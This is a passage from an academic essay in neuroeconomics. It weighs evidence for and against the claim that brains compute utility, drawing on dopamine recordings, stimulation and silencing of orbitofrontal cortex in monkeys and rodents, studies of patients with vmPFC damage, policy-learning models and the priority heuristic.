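Webb, Glimcher and Louie (2013), in *Rationalizing Context-Dependent Preferences*, draw out the consequences for behaviour. As a menu gets larger or its other options get better, people should choose more randomly and take the best option less often. They should also violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that a third option should not affect how someone chooses between the first two. (Von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom is a different condition, about swapping prizes within lotteries.)

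Experiments have not consistently confirmed this. *Consistent patterns of distractor effects during decision making* cites several reports that people choose the better of two options less often as a third becomes more valuable. But *Intraparietal stimulation disrupts negative distractor effects in human multi-alternative decision-making* finds little consensus on whether a third option makes such choices worse or better. *Value-based attentional capture affects multi-alternative decision making* describes a rival model by Chau and colleagues, which predicts that a valuable third option improves them. Attention could also explain the worse choices, since a valuable third option may distract people from the other two without changing how the brain represents the value of those two.

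Studies of learning are no more consistent. In *The timescale and direction of influence of a third inferior alternative* (2025), 98 people learned the values of three options and then estimated them. They gave the two better options lower values when the third had been relatively good, with moderate effects. Normalisation predicts this, but lowering both estimates need not make anyone choose worse. *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* found that divisive normalisation did not describe people's learned values well.

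The findings also depend on which brain area researchers record from. Louie, Grattan and Glimcher (2011), in *Reward-value based gain control*, found that cells in monkey LIP encoded the value of an eye movement relative to the alternatives. The menu-invariant cells were in OFC. *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* calls the evidence for divisive normalisation in the brain's valuation areas scant, but allows that normalisation may occur in areas such as the parietal cortex, which contains LIP. However, *Free choice shapes normalized value signals in medial orbitofrontal cortex* reports divisive normalisation in human OFC, though how much depended on the kind of choice people faced.

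The menu can even affect neural activity at one moment and not at another. *Transforming absolute value to categorical choice in primate superior colliculus* reports that activity in the monkey superior colliculus varied with the menu just after the monkey looked at an item. Later in the same look, activity for items of a given value no longer varied with the menu when the researchers separated the items the monkey would choose from those it would reject.

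Glimcher's two-stage model could accommodate much of this if OFC holds fairly stable values and the areas that select eye movements compare those values on a relative scale. A realist would then look for utility in the first stage and attribute some mistakes to the second. The human OFC result fits the model less well, and the disagreement about behaviour makes it hard to say how often such mistakes occur.

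### Dopamine and utility measured from gambles

The closest match between firing and utility comes from dopamine cells. Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, began by measuring the utility of juice to two monkeys by offering them gambles. They set the utility of 0.1 millilitres at 0 and that of 1.2 millilitres at 1. On one day, a monkey was indifferent between a fifty-fifty gamble on these amounts and 0.76 millilitres for certain, so 0.76 millilitres had a utility of 0.5. A gamble between 0.1 and 0.76 millilitres then located the amount with a utility of 0.25, and further gambles gave the other points on the utility curve.

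The curve was S-shaped. It grew steeper at first, which corresponds to liking risk, then straightened and finally flattened, which corresponds to avoiding it. It also predicted how much the monkeys valued 12 new gambles, and did so better than each gamble's average amount of juice did.

The experimenters then recorded from 83 dopamine cells while the monkeys made no choices. A cue announced one of three fifty-fifty gambles: 0.1 or 0.4 millilitres, 0.5 or 0.8, and 0.9 or 1.2. In each, the larger prize exceeded the average by 0.15 millilitres, so cells that signalled errors in millilitres should have responded equally to all three larger prizes. Cells that signalled errors in utility should have responded most to the 0.8-millilitre prize, because the utility curve was steepest around the middle gamble. For example, if utility rises by 0.3 between 0.5 and 0.8 millilitres, the larger prize has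 0.15 more utility than expected. If utility rises by only 0.1 between 0.1 and 0.4 millilitres, the larger prize has 0.05 more than expected.

The response to 0.8 millilitres was about twice as strong as those to 0.4 and 1.2. The cells thus reflected marginal utility, the extra utility from a little more juice. In another test, 37 cells responded to 12 amounts that arrived without warning, and their average responses correlated with the monkeys' utility curves at 0.94 and 0.97. Any two rising curves tend to correlate strongly, so the comparison of the three equal surprises is more persuasive.

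This supports premise 5 better than a match with choices between juices does, because the experimenters derived the curve from choices between gambles but recorded the cells when the monkeys had nothing to choose. Stauffer and colleagues point out that economics gives no reason to expect the response to receiving juice to follow a curve measured from earlier choices. Economists usually treat diminishing marginal utility as an as-if description of choice, but here the cells responded less to the same extra amount of juice where the monkey's utility curve was flatter.

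The experiment also suggests why a straight-line rule might be more than a convenience. The researchers fed the dopamine responses into a simulated learner that corrected its estimate a little after each reward. Its estimate for a gamble settled around the average of the responses to the two prizes. Using one monkey's responses, the learner assigned a higher value to a gamble on 0.1 or 1.2 millilitres than to one on 0.5 or 0.8, although both averaged 0.65. The monkey also preferred the first gamble. If real brains learn this way, the scale that matters for risk is the one on which they average, and theorists can't substitute its square. The simulation shows that dopamine responses could train such values but, as Stauffer and colleagues acknowledge, not that the monkey's utilities come from them.

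When the monkeys received the smaller prize, the responses of the cell populations were not significantly related to marginal utility. Dopamine cells fire slowly at rest, so their firing can't fall much when a reward is smaller than expected, and this may have hidden a relation. The match for the larger prizes also depends on the cells not adapting to each gamble, although dopamine cells did adapt in an earlier experiment. If they had adapted fully, the three responses would have been equal.

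The evidence also covers a narrow range of probabilities. The researchers made all three gambles in the main test fifty-fifty because people distort that probability least. The Allais paradox arises with other probabilities. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* (Schultz, 2024) calls the dopamine signal a "utility prediction error" and reports that monkeys' choices satisfy completeness, transitivity and continuity. That list omits the independence axiom, which expected utility also requires.

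### Axioms for brain activity

Stauffer and colleagues started with utility and looked for it in the brain. Caplin and Dean's axioms for a reward prediction error start from brain activity alone. Caplin and Dean, in *The Neuroeconomic Theory of Learning*, write *δ*(*z*, *p*) for the dopamine response when prize *z* comes from lottery *p*, and set out three axioms:

- Coherent prize dominance: if one prize produces a larger response than another when both could come from the same lottery, it does so for every lottery that could yield both.
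- Coherent lottery dominance: if a prize produces a larger response when it comes from one lottery than from another, so does every other prize that both lotteries could yield.
- No surprise equivalence: all prizes that were certain in advance produce the same response.

Activity that tracked only surprise would break the first axiom. A win is more surprising than a loss when the chance of winning is 25%, but less surprising when the chance is 75%, so the larger response would switch from one prize to the other.

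Caplin and Dean prove a representation theorem much like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, but about brain activity instead of preferences. Given two technical conditions, the responses satisfy the axioms if and only if one can write them as

*δ*(*z*, *p*) = *E*(*r*(*z*), *r*(*p*)).

*r*(*z*) is the reward experienced from the prize, and *r*(*p*) is the reward predicted from the lottery. *E* rises with experienced reward, falls with predicted reward and has the same value whenever the two are equal. With only two prizes, the axioms suffice without the technical conditions.

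The theorem determines only the order of rewards. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 could equally be 0, 1 and 100, with *E* adjusted to match. Caplin and Dean therefore criticise researchers who assume that a larger dopamine response means a larger difference in reward. That assumption is justified only if the response depends solely on the difference *r*(*z*) − *r*(*p*), which requires stronger assumptions. A neural counterpart of expected utility requires *r*(*p*) to be the average of the prizes' rewards, weighted by their probabilities. Either model connects with economics only if people also choose the lotteries with the highest *r*.

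Caplin (2010), in *Dopamine and Reward Prediction Error*, describes the experiment that tested the axioms in the striatum. Fourteen participants played lotteries in a scanner, and the researchers excluded two for moving too much. Participants could win or lose $5, with a 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% chance of winning. The researchers measured activity in the nucleus accumbens, a dopamine-rich part of the striatum, and pooled the remaining data as if they came from one person. The activity satisfied all three axioms, though it may have been a mixture of two signals that differed in timing and size. *Testing the reward prediction error hypothesis with an axiomatic model* reports that activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, the amygdala and the posterior cingulate cortex also satisfied the axioms, so the test does not identify a single place where the brain calculates the error.

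This experiment also could not test whether neural reward has the same spacing as utility. It had only two prizes, so the chance of winning the better one fully describes each lottery. Any reward scale that rises with this chance can be stretched to equal it, and then has the form of an expected utility. Testing the spacing would require at least three prizes, just as measuring the utility of Bangkok required gambles between Amsterdam and Cardiff.

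A constructivist can welcome the theorem, because the numbers *r* are again something a theorist builds to represent a pattern, and many different sets of numbers would do equally well. Finding the pattern in a brain scan instead of a list of purchases doesn't show that the brain contains the numbers. Caplin asks whether the recovered numbers are "rewards" and "beliefs" in the ordinary sense of the words, and whether they have any connection with behaviour.

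The realist gains a definition of reward that does not mention choice. Hayden and Niv had objected that researchers could measure worth only by what an animal picks. With Caplin and Dean's method, researchers could estimate *r* from responses to prizes and then check whether people choose the lotteries with the higher *r*. People might not, in which case *r* would describe a learning signal but not their utility. If they did, and if the spacing of *r* across three or more prizes matched the spacing of utility inferred from their gambles, it would be much harder to argue that utility is only a summary of choices.

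## Whether value signals cause choices

To test whether value signals cause choices (premise 6), researchers have to change the signals and see whether the choices change too.

### Stimulating cells that lie mixed together

Neuroscientists had already used electrical currents to change visual judgements. In the middle temporal area of a monkey's brain, cells that respond to movement in the same direction sit together in narrow columns. A weak current applied to one column biases the monkey's judgement of which way something is moving. A stronger current spreads to columns for other directions and makes the judgements less accurate.

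In the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), the cells that encode the value of one offered juice are mixed with those for the other, not grouped in separate columns, so an electric current excites both groups. If the current made both offers seem better by the same amount, the monkey's choices would not change.

Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices*, got round this problem by using range adaptation, which makes each extra spike represent more juice when the offers span a wider range. Suppose the offers of juice A span 10 units of value and the offers of juice B span 4, where a unit is the value of one drop of B. The cells for each juice vary their firing by 20 spikes a second across that juice's range. A current that adds 2 spikes a second to every cell therefore adds a tenth of each range, or 1 unit for juice A but only 0.4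 for juice B. If the monkey was indifferent between one drop of A and three drops of B without the current, it should now be indifferent between one drop of A and 3.6 drops of B.

In general, the predicted change in relative value is

*δρ* = (*δr* / *Δr*) × (*ΔV*<sub>A</sub> − *ΔV*<sub>B</sub>) / *u*<sub>B</sub>,

where *δr* is the extra firing, *Δr* is the cells' range of firing, *ΔV*<sub>A</sub> and *ΔV*<sub>B</sub> are the ranges of value on offer, and *u*<sub>B</sub> is the value of one drop of B. The current should favour whichever juice has the wider range, and swapping the ranges should reverse the bias.

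The researchers tested this on two monkeys in 97 sessions. On about half of the trials, they ran a 50-microampere current through the electrode for the one second that the offers were on screen. In both monkeys, the current tended to shift choices toward the juice with the wider range. The change in relative value correlated with the difference in ranges at 0.53 in one monkey and 0.29 in the other, so this difference explained about 28% and 8% of the variation between sessions. Some scatter was to be expected, because an electrode does not work equally well every time.

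A referee suggested in the journal's *Peer Review File* that the effect might have a simpler cause. The current could have stopped the monkeys from processing either offer, so that they fell back on the juice they had been choosing most often. This could have produced the same bias, because that juice usually had the wider range as well. In response, the researchers analyzed 31 sessions in which the monkeys had split their choices almost evenly, and found that the correlation was at least as strong as in the full set. They had also run 33 pairs of back-to-back sessions with the same juices and the electrode left in place, changing only the ranges. The bias usually moved in the predicted direction, so neither the juices nor the position of the electrode can explain it.

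The current must also have excited chosen juice cells and chosen value cells, since they lie in the same tissue. But exciting either type should not favour the juice with the wider range of values, because chosen juice cells do not adapt to the range and chosen value cells adapt to the wider of the two ranges whichever juice the monkey takes. The offer value cells are therefore the likely cause of the bias towards that juice.

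The result also supports the proposal by Rustichini and colleagues that later stages correct for range adaptation, because without a correction, 2 extra spikes for each juice would cancel out.

### Stronger and weaker currents

Ballesta and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the two offers appeared one after the other. A current of at least 100 µA during either offer made the monkeys choose the other one more often. The researchers concluded that strong currents interfere with the valuation of whichever juice is on the screen.

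Current during the second offer, but not the first, also made choices noisier. The monkeys could compare the juices only once they had seen both, so the researchers suggested that the current had disrupted the comparison. At 50 µA, the current still biased choices towards the other offer but did not make them noisier, and at 25 µA it had neither effect.

The current makes cells fire more, so it is odd that it counts against the juice on the screen. When a referee asked about this, the researchers offered two explanations. Cells that are already firing fast for that juice may have less room to speed up, so the current would add more value to the absent juice. Alternatively, a strong current may set off spikes that travel backwards along a cell's fibre and cancel the natural ones, so the cell's output no longer depends on the offer. The referee pointed out that the first explanation fits badly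 with the straight-line responses assumed in the range experiment. The researchers replied that strong currents might push cells beyond the range in which their responses are roughly straight, but conceded that this was "at best partial".

Another referee in the *Peer Review File* warned that strong currents can excite fibres that merely pass through an area, and so disrupt other parts of the brain. This referee also thought the results were evidence against the idea that OFC compares the values. A comparison requires both values at once, so a current during the second offer should have affected both and produced little bias. But the bias was about as strong as when the current came during the first offer.

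The researchers answered with recordings from an earlier study. Offer value cells stop firing for the first offer before the second appears, and the value of the first offer seems to set the starting activity of the chosen juice cells. The current could therefore affect the two values unequally even if OFC compares them. The reply shows that the results are compatible with a comparison in OFC, not that one takes place there.

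*Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* addressed this question with currents of only 5 to 15 µA, too weak to spread far beyond OFC. In 42 sessions with current during the second offer, choices became noisier, but the relative value of the juices did not shift and neither offer gained an advantage. The noise could have come from the values themselves, the comparison, or the preparation of the eye movement. In 49 sessions with current during the first offer, choices did not become noisier. The monkeys did not respond more slowly, make more errors, or fall back on habits such as looking to the same side. Since primate OFC contains few if any signals about movement, the paper concluded that the current had disrupted the comparison.

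The timing of the effect also counts against some rival theories. In one, a chooser builds up evidence for whichever option it is attending to. Showing the offers one at a time should mimic these shifts of attention, so electrical current during either offer should have made choices noisier.

However, the effect did not grow steadily with the current. Choices became noisier at 5 to 15 µA and at 125 µA, but not at 25 or 50 µA. The researchers speculate that the weakest currents mainly excite small inhibitory cells, upsetting the balance between excitation and inhibition on which the comparison depends, while intermediate currents excite both kinds of cell and preserve the balance. Without recordings from those cells during stimulation, this explanation remains a guess. The evidence that OFC compares values is weaker than the evidence that its offer value cells can bias choice.

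### Switching the area off

The stimulation experiments show that OFC activity can alter a choice, but not that the animal needs the OFC to choose. To test whether it does, researchers have to silence the area. In rodents they can do this with optogenetics, which makes chosen cells sensitive to light so that light from an optical fibre can switch them on or off within a trial.

Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, adapted the juice experiment to mice, which chose between water and sugar water. An odour on each side identified the liquid, and the odour's concentration indicated the amount. On randomly chosen trials, light activated inhibitory cells that shut down the lateral orbital area, the likely counterpart of monkey OFC. In all seven mice, choices became noisier and the relative value of the liquids varied erratically from session to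 session. Most also relied more on simple patterns, such as favouring one side or repeating the previous choice. The light had no such effects on three control mice whose cells were not sensitive to it.

The virus that carried the light-sensitive protein had spread to neighbouring areas in the five mice that received it by injection. The researchers compared the extent of the spread with the size of the deficit, and more infection was associated with noisier choices only in the lateral orbital area. This evidence is weak because the comparison covered twelve areas in only five mice. The researchers also could not definitively rule out that silencing the area had impaired the mice's processing of odours.

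Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, used pictures instead of odours to offer rats a choice between blackcurrant- and lemon-flavoured water. Each picture's pattern identified the flavour, and its size usually indicated the amount. When the researchers silenced OFC in 12 rats while the pictures were on screen, the rats chose the larger reward less reliably and took longer over easy choices. Their usual flavour preferences, which in some animals had stayed stable for four months, did not predict their preferences on these trials.

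The same rats then did a task with only one picture and one possible response. They responded faster when the picture signaled a larger reward, even with OFC silenced. Evidently they could still see the pictures, move normally and remember how much water each one signaled. So at least some information about reward size survives without OFC, but the rats could no longer use it reliably when they had two options.

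Gore and colleagues also silenced only the connection from OFC to the dorsomedial striatum, which helps to select actions. The rats again became worse at choosing the larger reward, but this time their flavour preferences did not change. This result counts against the idea that OFC sends out a single overall value for each option, since cutting off such a signal should affect choices about flavour as well as amount. Gore and colleagues suggest that information about flavour leaves OFC by a different route.

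Other experiments on rats found no effect on choice. *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values* (Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum, 2021) reviews a study in which rats chose between types of food pellet by touching one of two screens. Silencing OFC in well-trained rats did not alter their preferences or make their choices noisier or less transitive. Zhou and colleagues add that most reward-guided behaviour studied in laboratories, such as learning that one cue means food and another does not, also persists without OFC. They argue that this should not be possible if OFC's core function is to calculate economic value.

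OFC did matter when the rats had to revise their preferences. Rats fed one kind of pellet before the session normally changed their choices, but with OFC silenced, they kept to their established preferences as if they had not eaten. They also took longer to settle on a stable preference when two familiar pellets appeared together for the first time.

Kuwabara and colleagues doubt that OFC was fully silenced in the original pellet experiment. The light-sensitive protein used there often works less well than the one they used in mice, and the virus that delivers it takes time to infect cells. The original researchers tested ordinary choices first and revised preferences later, when the silencing would have been more effective. If so, the difference between the two results might reflect the order of the tests rather than the function of OFC. Gore and colleagues suggest instead that rats that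 repeatedly see the same pairs may form a habit for each pair, so they no longer need to weigh the options. Their own rats saw pairs only during testing.

### Values for learning instead of choosing

An animal can compare the expected value of an option with the values of other options to choose between them, or with the reward it receives to learn. In the juice experiments, the monkey chooses a juice and then receives it, so a cell that tracks the juice's value could be involved in either choice or learning.

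*Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* (Miller, Botvinick and colleagues, 2022) used a two-step task to separate value's role in learning from its role in choice. The rat first pokes its nose into one of two choice ports. One choice port lights up the left outcome port 80% of the time and the right outcome port 20% of the time, and the other does the reverse. The rat then has to enter the lit port. One outcome port gives water 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swap without warning.

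The rat therefore chooses between the choice ports but learns about the outcome ports. If it values the left outcome port at 0.8 and the right at 0.2, the choice port that leads left 80% of the time is worth 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the other is worth 0.32. The rats' behaviour suggested that they did something like this. If a choice led to the less likely outcome port and the rat got water there, the rat was less likely to repeat the choice than after a reward at the usual port, because the other choice port led to the rewarded port more often.

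The researchers recorded 477 units, either single cells or small groups of cells, in the OFC of six rats. In 36% of the units, activity varied with the value of the outcome port the rat was visiting. Activity varied with the difference in value between the choice ports in only 7%, and with the value of the chosen port in 13%. Each percentage is from the moment in the trial when that signal was most common.

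In nine other rats, the researchers silenced OFC on a small share of trials. When they silenced it while the rat was at the outcome port, the rat's next choice depended less on what it had learned from past outcomes. Silencing OFC from the end of the drink until the next choice had no detectable effect.

The researchers then used a model of the rats' behaviour to work out what the silencing had impaired. The model updates the value of an outcome port roughly as follows:

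new value = *a* × old value + *b* × reward + (1 − *a* − *b*) × average value.

Suppose *a* and *b* are both one half and the average value is 0.5. If a port gives no water, its value falls from 0.8 to 0.4, or from 0.2 to 0.1, so the rat's earlier experience still makes a difference of 0.3. If silencing OFC halves *a*, the new values become 0.325 and 0.175, and earlier experience makes a difference of only 0.15. A reward on the latest trial would still add 0.5.

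Impairing other parts of the model produced different patterns:

| What is weakened | Influence of the latest outcome | Influence of earlier outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the choice ports' values in choosing | Falls | Falls |
| Use of the reward in learning | Falls | Unchanged |
| Use of the old value in learning | Unchanged | Falls |
| OFC, in the rats | No detectable change | Falls |

The rats' results matched the third row. Miller and colleagues conclude that OFC sends information about expected reward to a learning process elsewhere in the brain and does not directly drive choice in this task.

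The model suggests that silencing OFC while a rat was drinking did not disrupt a decision about its next choice. The rat could already have been deciding, because nothing new appears at the start of a trial, but disrupting that decision should have reduced the influence of the latest outcome along with that of the earlier ones, as in the first row. This conclusion depends on the researchers finding no change in the influence of the latest outcome, and nine rats might be too few to reveal a small one.

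### Why the results disagree

Species differences cannot be the whole explanation. Kuwabara and colleagues' mice chose worse without OFC, and so did Gore and colleagues' rats, which were the same strain as the rats in the two-step task.

The researchers may have been studying different areas. Gore and colleagues targeted the ventrolateral part of OFC, while the two-step experiment concerned the lateral part and the area next to it. It is also unclear how either corresponds to monkey OFC. Miller and colleagues suggest that the rodent area may combine functions that primates divide between OFC and the nearby ventrolateral prefrontal cortex. They cite an experiment in which monkeys learned which of three options was most rewarding. Lesions to OFC and vmPFC that spared passing fibres impaired neither learning nor choosing, while lesions to the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex impaired learning.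 This makes it harder to argue that monkeys need OFC for every choice based on value.

The tasks differed more clearly, because rats in the two-step task received only fixed-size drops of water and never had to weigh one kind of good against another. Padoa-Schioppa's theory concerns choices between goods, and these might be the choices that depend on OFC. The pellet experiments count against this, because those rats chose between different foods without needing OFC.

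Miller and colleagues also consider an explanation that covers more of the evidence. OFC may help an animal revise how it chooses, and different tasks may require this at different times. In the two-step task, the rat has to revise its plan after each outcome. In the experiment by Gore and colleagues, the rats had hardly seen the paired pictures together, so they had to work out what to do while the pictures were on the screen. The well-trained rats in the pellet experiment had nothing to revise until the researchers changed their appetite or introduced a new pair.

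This explanation fits the monkeys less well. They had plenty of practice at choosing between amounts of juice, but a current of 50 µA still shifted their choices. Perhaps they could have chosen without OFC but still responded to an artificial signal from it. The mice are harder to explain, since silencing OFC disrupted their choices even after weeks of training. Unless it did so by impairing their sense of smell, either mice depend on OFC for familiar choices or the pellet experiment did not silence the area well enough.

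On balance, offer-value cells in monkey orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) can influence choice, and rodents need OFC for some choices. None of these experiments supports the stronger claim that animals always choose by comparing values in OFC.

### People with damage to vmPFC

Researchers cannot silence deep parts of the human brain at will, so they study people with damage there. *Ventromedial Frontal Lobe Damage Disrupts Value Maximization in Humans* (Camille, Griffiths and colleagues, 2011) used a method from experimental economics to measure how far patients' choices violated utility theory. It reports that their choices between real foods were inconsistent with maximising subjective value. *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts the accuracy but not the speed* (Henri-Bhargava and colleagues, 2012) points out that deciding between chocolate and vanilla involves no risk or ambiguity. Such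 choices are therefore a good test, because patients who have trouble with them probably have trouble comparing values.

Inconsistent choices can have two different causes, however. A patient might have no ranking at all, and always choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Or the patient might have a consistent ranking at any one time, but one that changes between occasions. Both patients would sometimes choose in a circle, so counting circular choices does not distinguish them.

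Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, distinguished them by repeating each choice. They tested 13 people with ventromedial damage, 10 with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe and 20 healthy people. Participants chose between two artworks, two brands of chocolate bar or two gambles. Each category had five items, and participants saw each of the ten possible pairs 15 times.

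The test allows a person's ranking to change from trial to trial, but requires each ranking to be transitive. A transitive ranking can satisfy at most two of the three statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A", so over many trials their percentages can add up to at most 200. Changing transitive rankings could therefore produce the choices of someone who makes each of these choices 60% of the time, for a total of 180, but not those of someone who makes each 80% of the time, for a total of 240.

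None of the patients with ventromedial damage significantly violated this requirement in any category, across 39 tests. People with other frontal damage had one violation in 30 tests, and healthy people had five in 60. The ventromedial patients made more circular choices than the healthy people (about 10% against 6%), but so did the people with other frontal damage. However, a model of choices and response times indicated that the ventromedial patients' decisions were noisier than those of either comparison group. Yu and colleagues conclude that people need this region for stable preferences but not for transitive ones.

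Noise also makes the test easier to pass. A person who picked at random would pass, because they would make each of the three choices 50% of the time, for a total of 150. One patient's choices between artworks were fairly close to random. In every pair, this patient chose the overall favourite of the two between 53% and 73% of the time. Another patient chose one artwork over each of the other four at least 93% of the time, which is better evidence of an underlying ranking. Random choice therefore doesn't explain the whole group's results well, but the test cannot show that every patient had an underlying ranking.

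Ventromedial damage usually has small effects on consistency. *Economic and social values in the brain* notes that studies do not always find these effects, and that patients can still make decisions readily. Patients may even choose better in one respect. In *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making*, Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues (2021) asked people to pick the option more likely to win and then bet on it. Healthy people's bets depended partly on their previous bets, and this bias was weaker in people with medial prefrontal damage.

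Some deficits are more specific. The patients in *Selective impairment of goal-directed decision-making following lesions* kept choosing a food after they had eaten their fill of it, even though they rated it as no more pleasant than healthy people did. They presumably knew the food had lost its appeal but did not use this to guide their choices. In *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, 25 patients and 55 other people chose between resting and exerting effort to earn rewards. The patients were less sensitive overall to how much effort a reward required, but only damage to certain parts of vmPFC affected their sensitivity to the size of the reward. If vmPFC held a single net value for each option, one would expect damage to affect sensitivity to effort and reward together.

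### What survival after damage means for realism

If people's choices still fit a utility function after damage to vmPFC, then such a fit cannot show that a signal in vmPFC produced the choices. More precisely, the patients' choices fit a random utility model, but Glimcher's theory needs such a model for healthy people too.

This is therefore a problem for a realist who identifies utility with activity in vmPFC alone. One possible reply is that the damage left enough of the region intact to provide a weaker, noisier signal, which would explain why the patients' preferences became less stable without losing their order. Another is that several areas hold values and vmPFC makes those values more reliable. The rats with OFC silenced still responded faster for larger rewards, which gives the second reply some support, although their task did not require a choice.

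Both answers make realism harder to test. If interfering with a region changes a choice, the realist can say that the region carries utility, and if the choice doesn't change, the realist can say that utility is also carried elsewhere. To avoid this, the realist has to say in advance which areas hold the values and what should happen when all of them are disabled.

Noisier choices are also weak evidence about what a region does, because damage that disturbs attention or memory could cause them. The 50 µA experiment is more informative because the researchers used the range of values on offer to predict which juice would be chosen more often, and a general disturbance would not explain why the bias depended on those ranges. The experiment remains the best evidence for premise 6, but it involved only two monkeys choosing between juices, and it doesn't show that the spacing of the signal matches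 the monkeys' utilities for gambles.

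## Choice without computing values

The stimulation experiments show that changing activity in OFC can change a monkey's choice, but they don't show that monkeys ordinarily choose by giving each option a value and taking the highest, as premise 2 of the argument assumes. Other mechanisms could produce much the same choices. Hayden and Niv doubt that brains routinely compute values. They point out that a very thirsty person can choose an orange over a car, and a person who needs to get somewhere can choose the car, without working out what either is worth.

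### Learning what to do, not what it is worth

Reinforcement learning, the study of how animals and machines can learn from reward, includes many methods that adjust a policy directly. One is the actor-critic method, which some neuroscientists think the basal ganglia use. Its critic keeps a single estimate, *V*, of how much reward to expect in the current situation, given what the learner usually does there. Its actor stores the strength of the learner's tendency to take each available action. The critic learns *V* from prediction errors, as in the model that Wu and Glimcher favour. The actor uses the same errors, strengthening the tendency to take the action just chosen if the error was positive and weakening it if the error was negative.

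Hayden and Niv give the example of four actions that yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. Suppose *V* is 2 when the animal tries the third action. The error is 1, so that action becomes more likely, and as the animal repeats it, *V* climbs towards 3. If the animal then tries the fourth action, its 3 drops produce almost no error, so the tendency to choose it barely changes. The four tendencies can end up as 0, 0, 1 and 0. The animal gets as much juice as possible, but its tendencies don't show that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first. The critic doesn't have this information either, because it holds only one number for the whole situation.

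Removing the third action would test whether an animal had learned this way. An animal that had stored a value for each action would switch straight to the fourth, while one with these tendencies would have to relearn which of the remaining three was best.

Researchers have tried something similar with people by showing them familiar options in new combinations. In *Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning* (2015), Palminteri, Khamassi and colleagues had 28 people learn about pairs of symbols by trial and error. In some pairs, each symbol sometimes won €0.50, and in others, each sometimes lost €0.50. For half of the pairs, people also saw the outcome of the symbol they didn't choose. Afterwards, the researchers showed the symbols in every possible pairing and asked which had the higher value.

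| Symbol | Average outcome (cents) | Difference from its pair's average (cents) | Better of its pair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins on 75% of trials | +37.5 | +12.5 | Yes |
| Wins on 25% of trials | +12.5 | −12.5 | No |
| Loses on 25% of trials | −12.5 | +12.5 | Yes |
| Loses on 75% of trials | −37.5 | −12.5 | No |

When people had seen both outcomes during learning, they later chose the symbol that lost on 25% of trials more often than the symbol that won on 25%, even though the first lost them money on average and the second earned it. Hayden and Niv take this as evidence of policy learning, in which people became used to choosing the first symbol and rejecting the second, and carried these tendencies into the new pairings.

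Palminteri and colleagues think instead that people learned values measured against the average for each pair. During learning, people chose the better winning symbol and the better losing symbol about equally often. If they had learned only a policy, the two symbols would have been equally attractive afterwards, but people chose the winning one more often. The researchers' model learned each pair's average gradually, so it corrected for that average only in part. It gave the symbol that won on 25% of trials a value of −4.8 cents and the symbol that lost on 25% a value of +4.9 cents. vmPFC activity also fitted these relative values better than absolute ones.

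Hayden and Niv acknowledge that valuation models can explain many context effects by range normalisation, in which the brain encodes where an outcome falls within the range on offer. This would also explain the result here, because the symbol that wins on 25% of trials averages a quarter of the way up from 0 to 50 cents, while the symbol that loses on 25% averages three quarters of the way up from −50 cents to 0. The experiment is therefore evidence only against values that ignore context.

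Other results favour policies more directly. Hayden and Niv cite Li and Daw (2011), who also showed people the outcomes of both the chosen and the rejected option. Behaviour and signals in the basal ganglia suggested that people adjusted their preferences for the two options in opposite directions, as if learning which to favour rather than what each was worth. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* compared two models of how nine mice learned to collect a reward after a cue. The policy-learning model fitted better than a value-learning model with the same number of adjustable parameters. The mice weren't choosing between goods, so the result may not extend to choices between apple and grape juice.

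The obvious reply is that a critic computes values. In *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, Sripada (2026) adds that even policy methods without a critic add up the rewards that follow an action and use the total to adjust the policy. The total can combine different kinds of reward, such as food and safety, so it serves as a common currency while the animal learns, even if the animal doesn't consult it when choosing. *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) argues that policy methods need values for learning but not for acting, and traces this need to the goal of maximising reward, which all the standard methods share.

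This seems right about learning. If juice and electric shocks produced errors in unrelated units, the actor could not learn to balance them. Hayden and Niv accept that reinforcement learning assumes a common scale for rewards in this sense. But Glimcher's theory also requires a value for each option at the moment of choice, and an actor-critic learner has none. Sripada therefore defends a common currency that can be absent from the decision itself. The rat experiment in which OFC supplied values for learning but not for choice fits Sripada's account better than Glimcher's.

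### Heuristics and ranks

A chooser can also do without values by following a heuristic, a simple rule that ignores some of the information. The priority heuristic, proposed by Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *The Priority Heuristic*, is a rule for choosing between gambles. For gambles that can only win money, it has three steps:

1. Compare the worst outcomes. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize on offer, take the gamble with the better one.
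2. Otherwise, compare the chances of the worst outcomes. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the gamble with the lower chance.
3. Otherwise, take the gamble with the larger best prize.

One choice is between $2,400 for certain and a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The worst outcomes, $2,400 and nothing, differ by more than a tenth of the largest prize ($250), so someone using the heuristic takes the certain money at the first step. The other choice is between a 33% chance of $2,500 and a 34% chance of $2,400. The worst outcome is nothing either way, and the chances of getting it, 67% and 66%, are too close to settle the choice, so the chooser goes by the larger prize and takes the 33% chance of $2,500. This pair of answers is the Allais paradox. Brandstätter and colleagues report that the heuristic also predicts that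 people buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

The heuristic makes no trade-offs. Suppose the experimenter improves the first lottery to a 98% chance of $2,500, a 1% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. If people weigh chances and prizes on one scale, some should now switch to the lottery. The heuristic predicts that nobody will, because the worst outcomes haven't changed.

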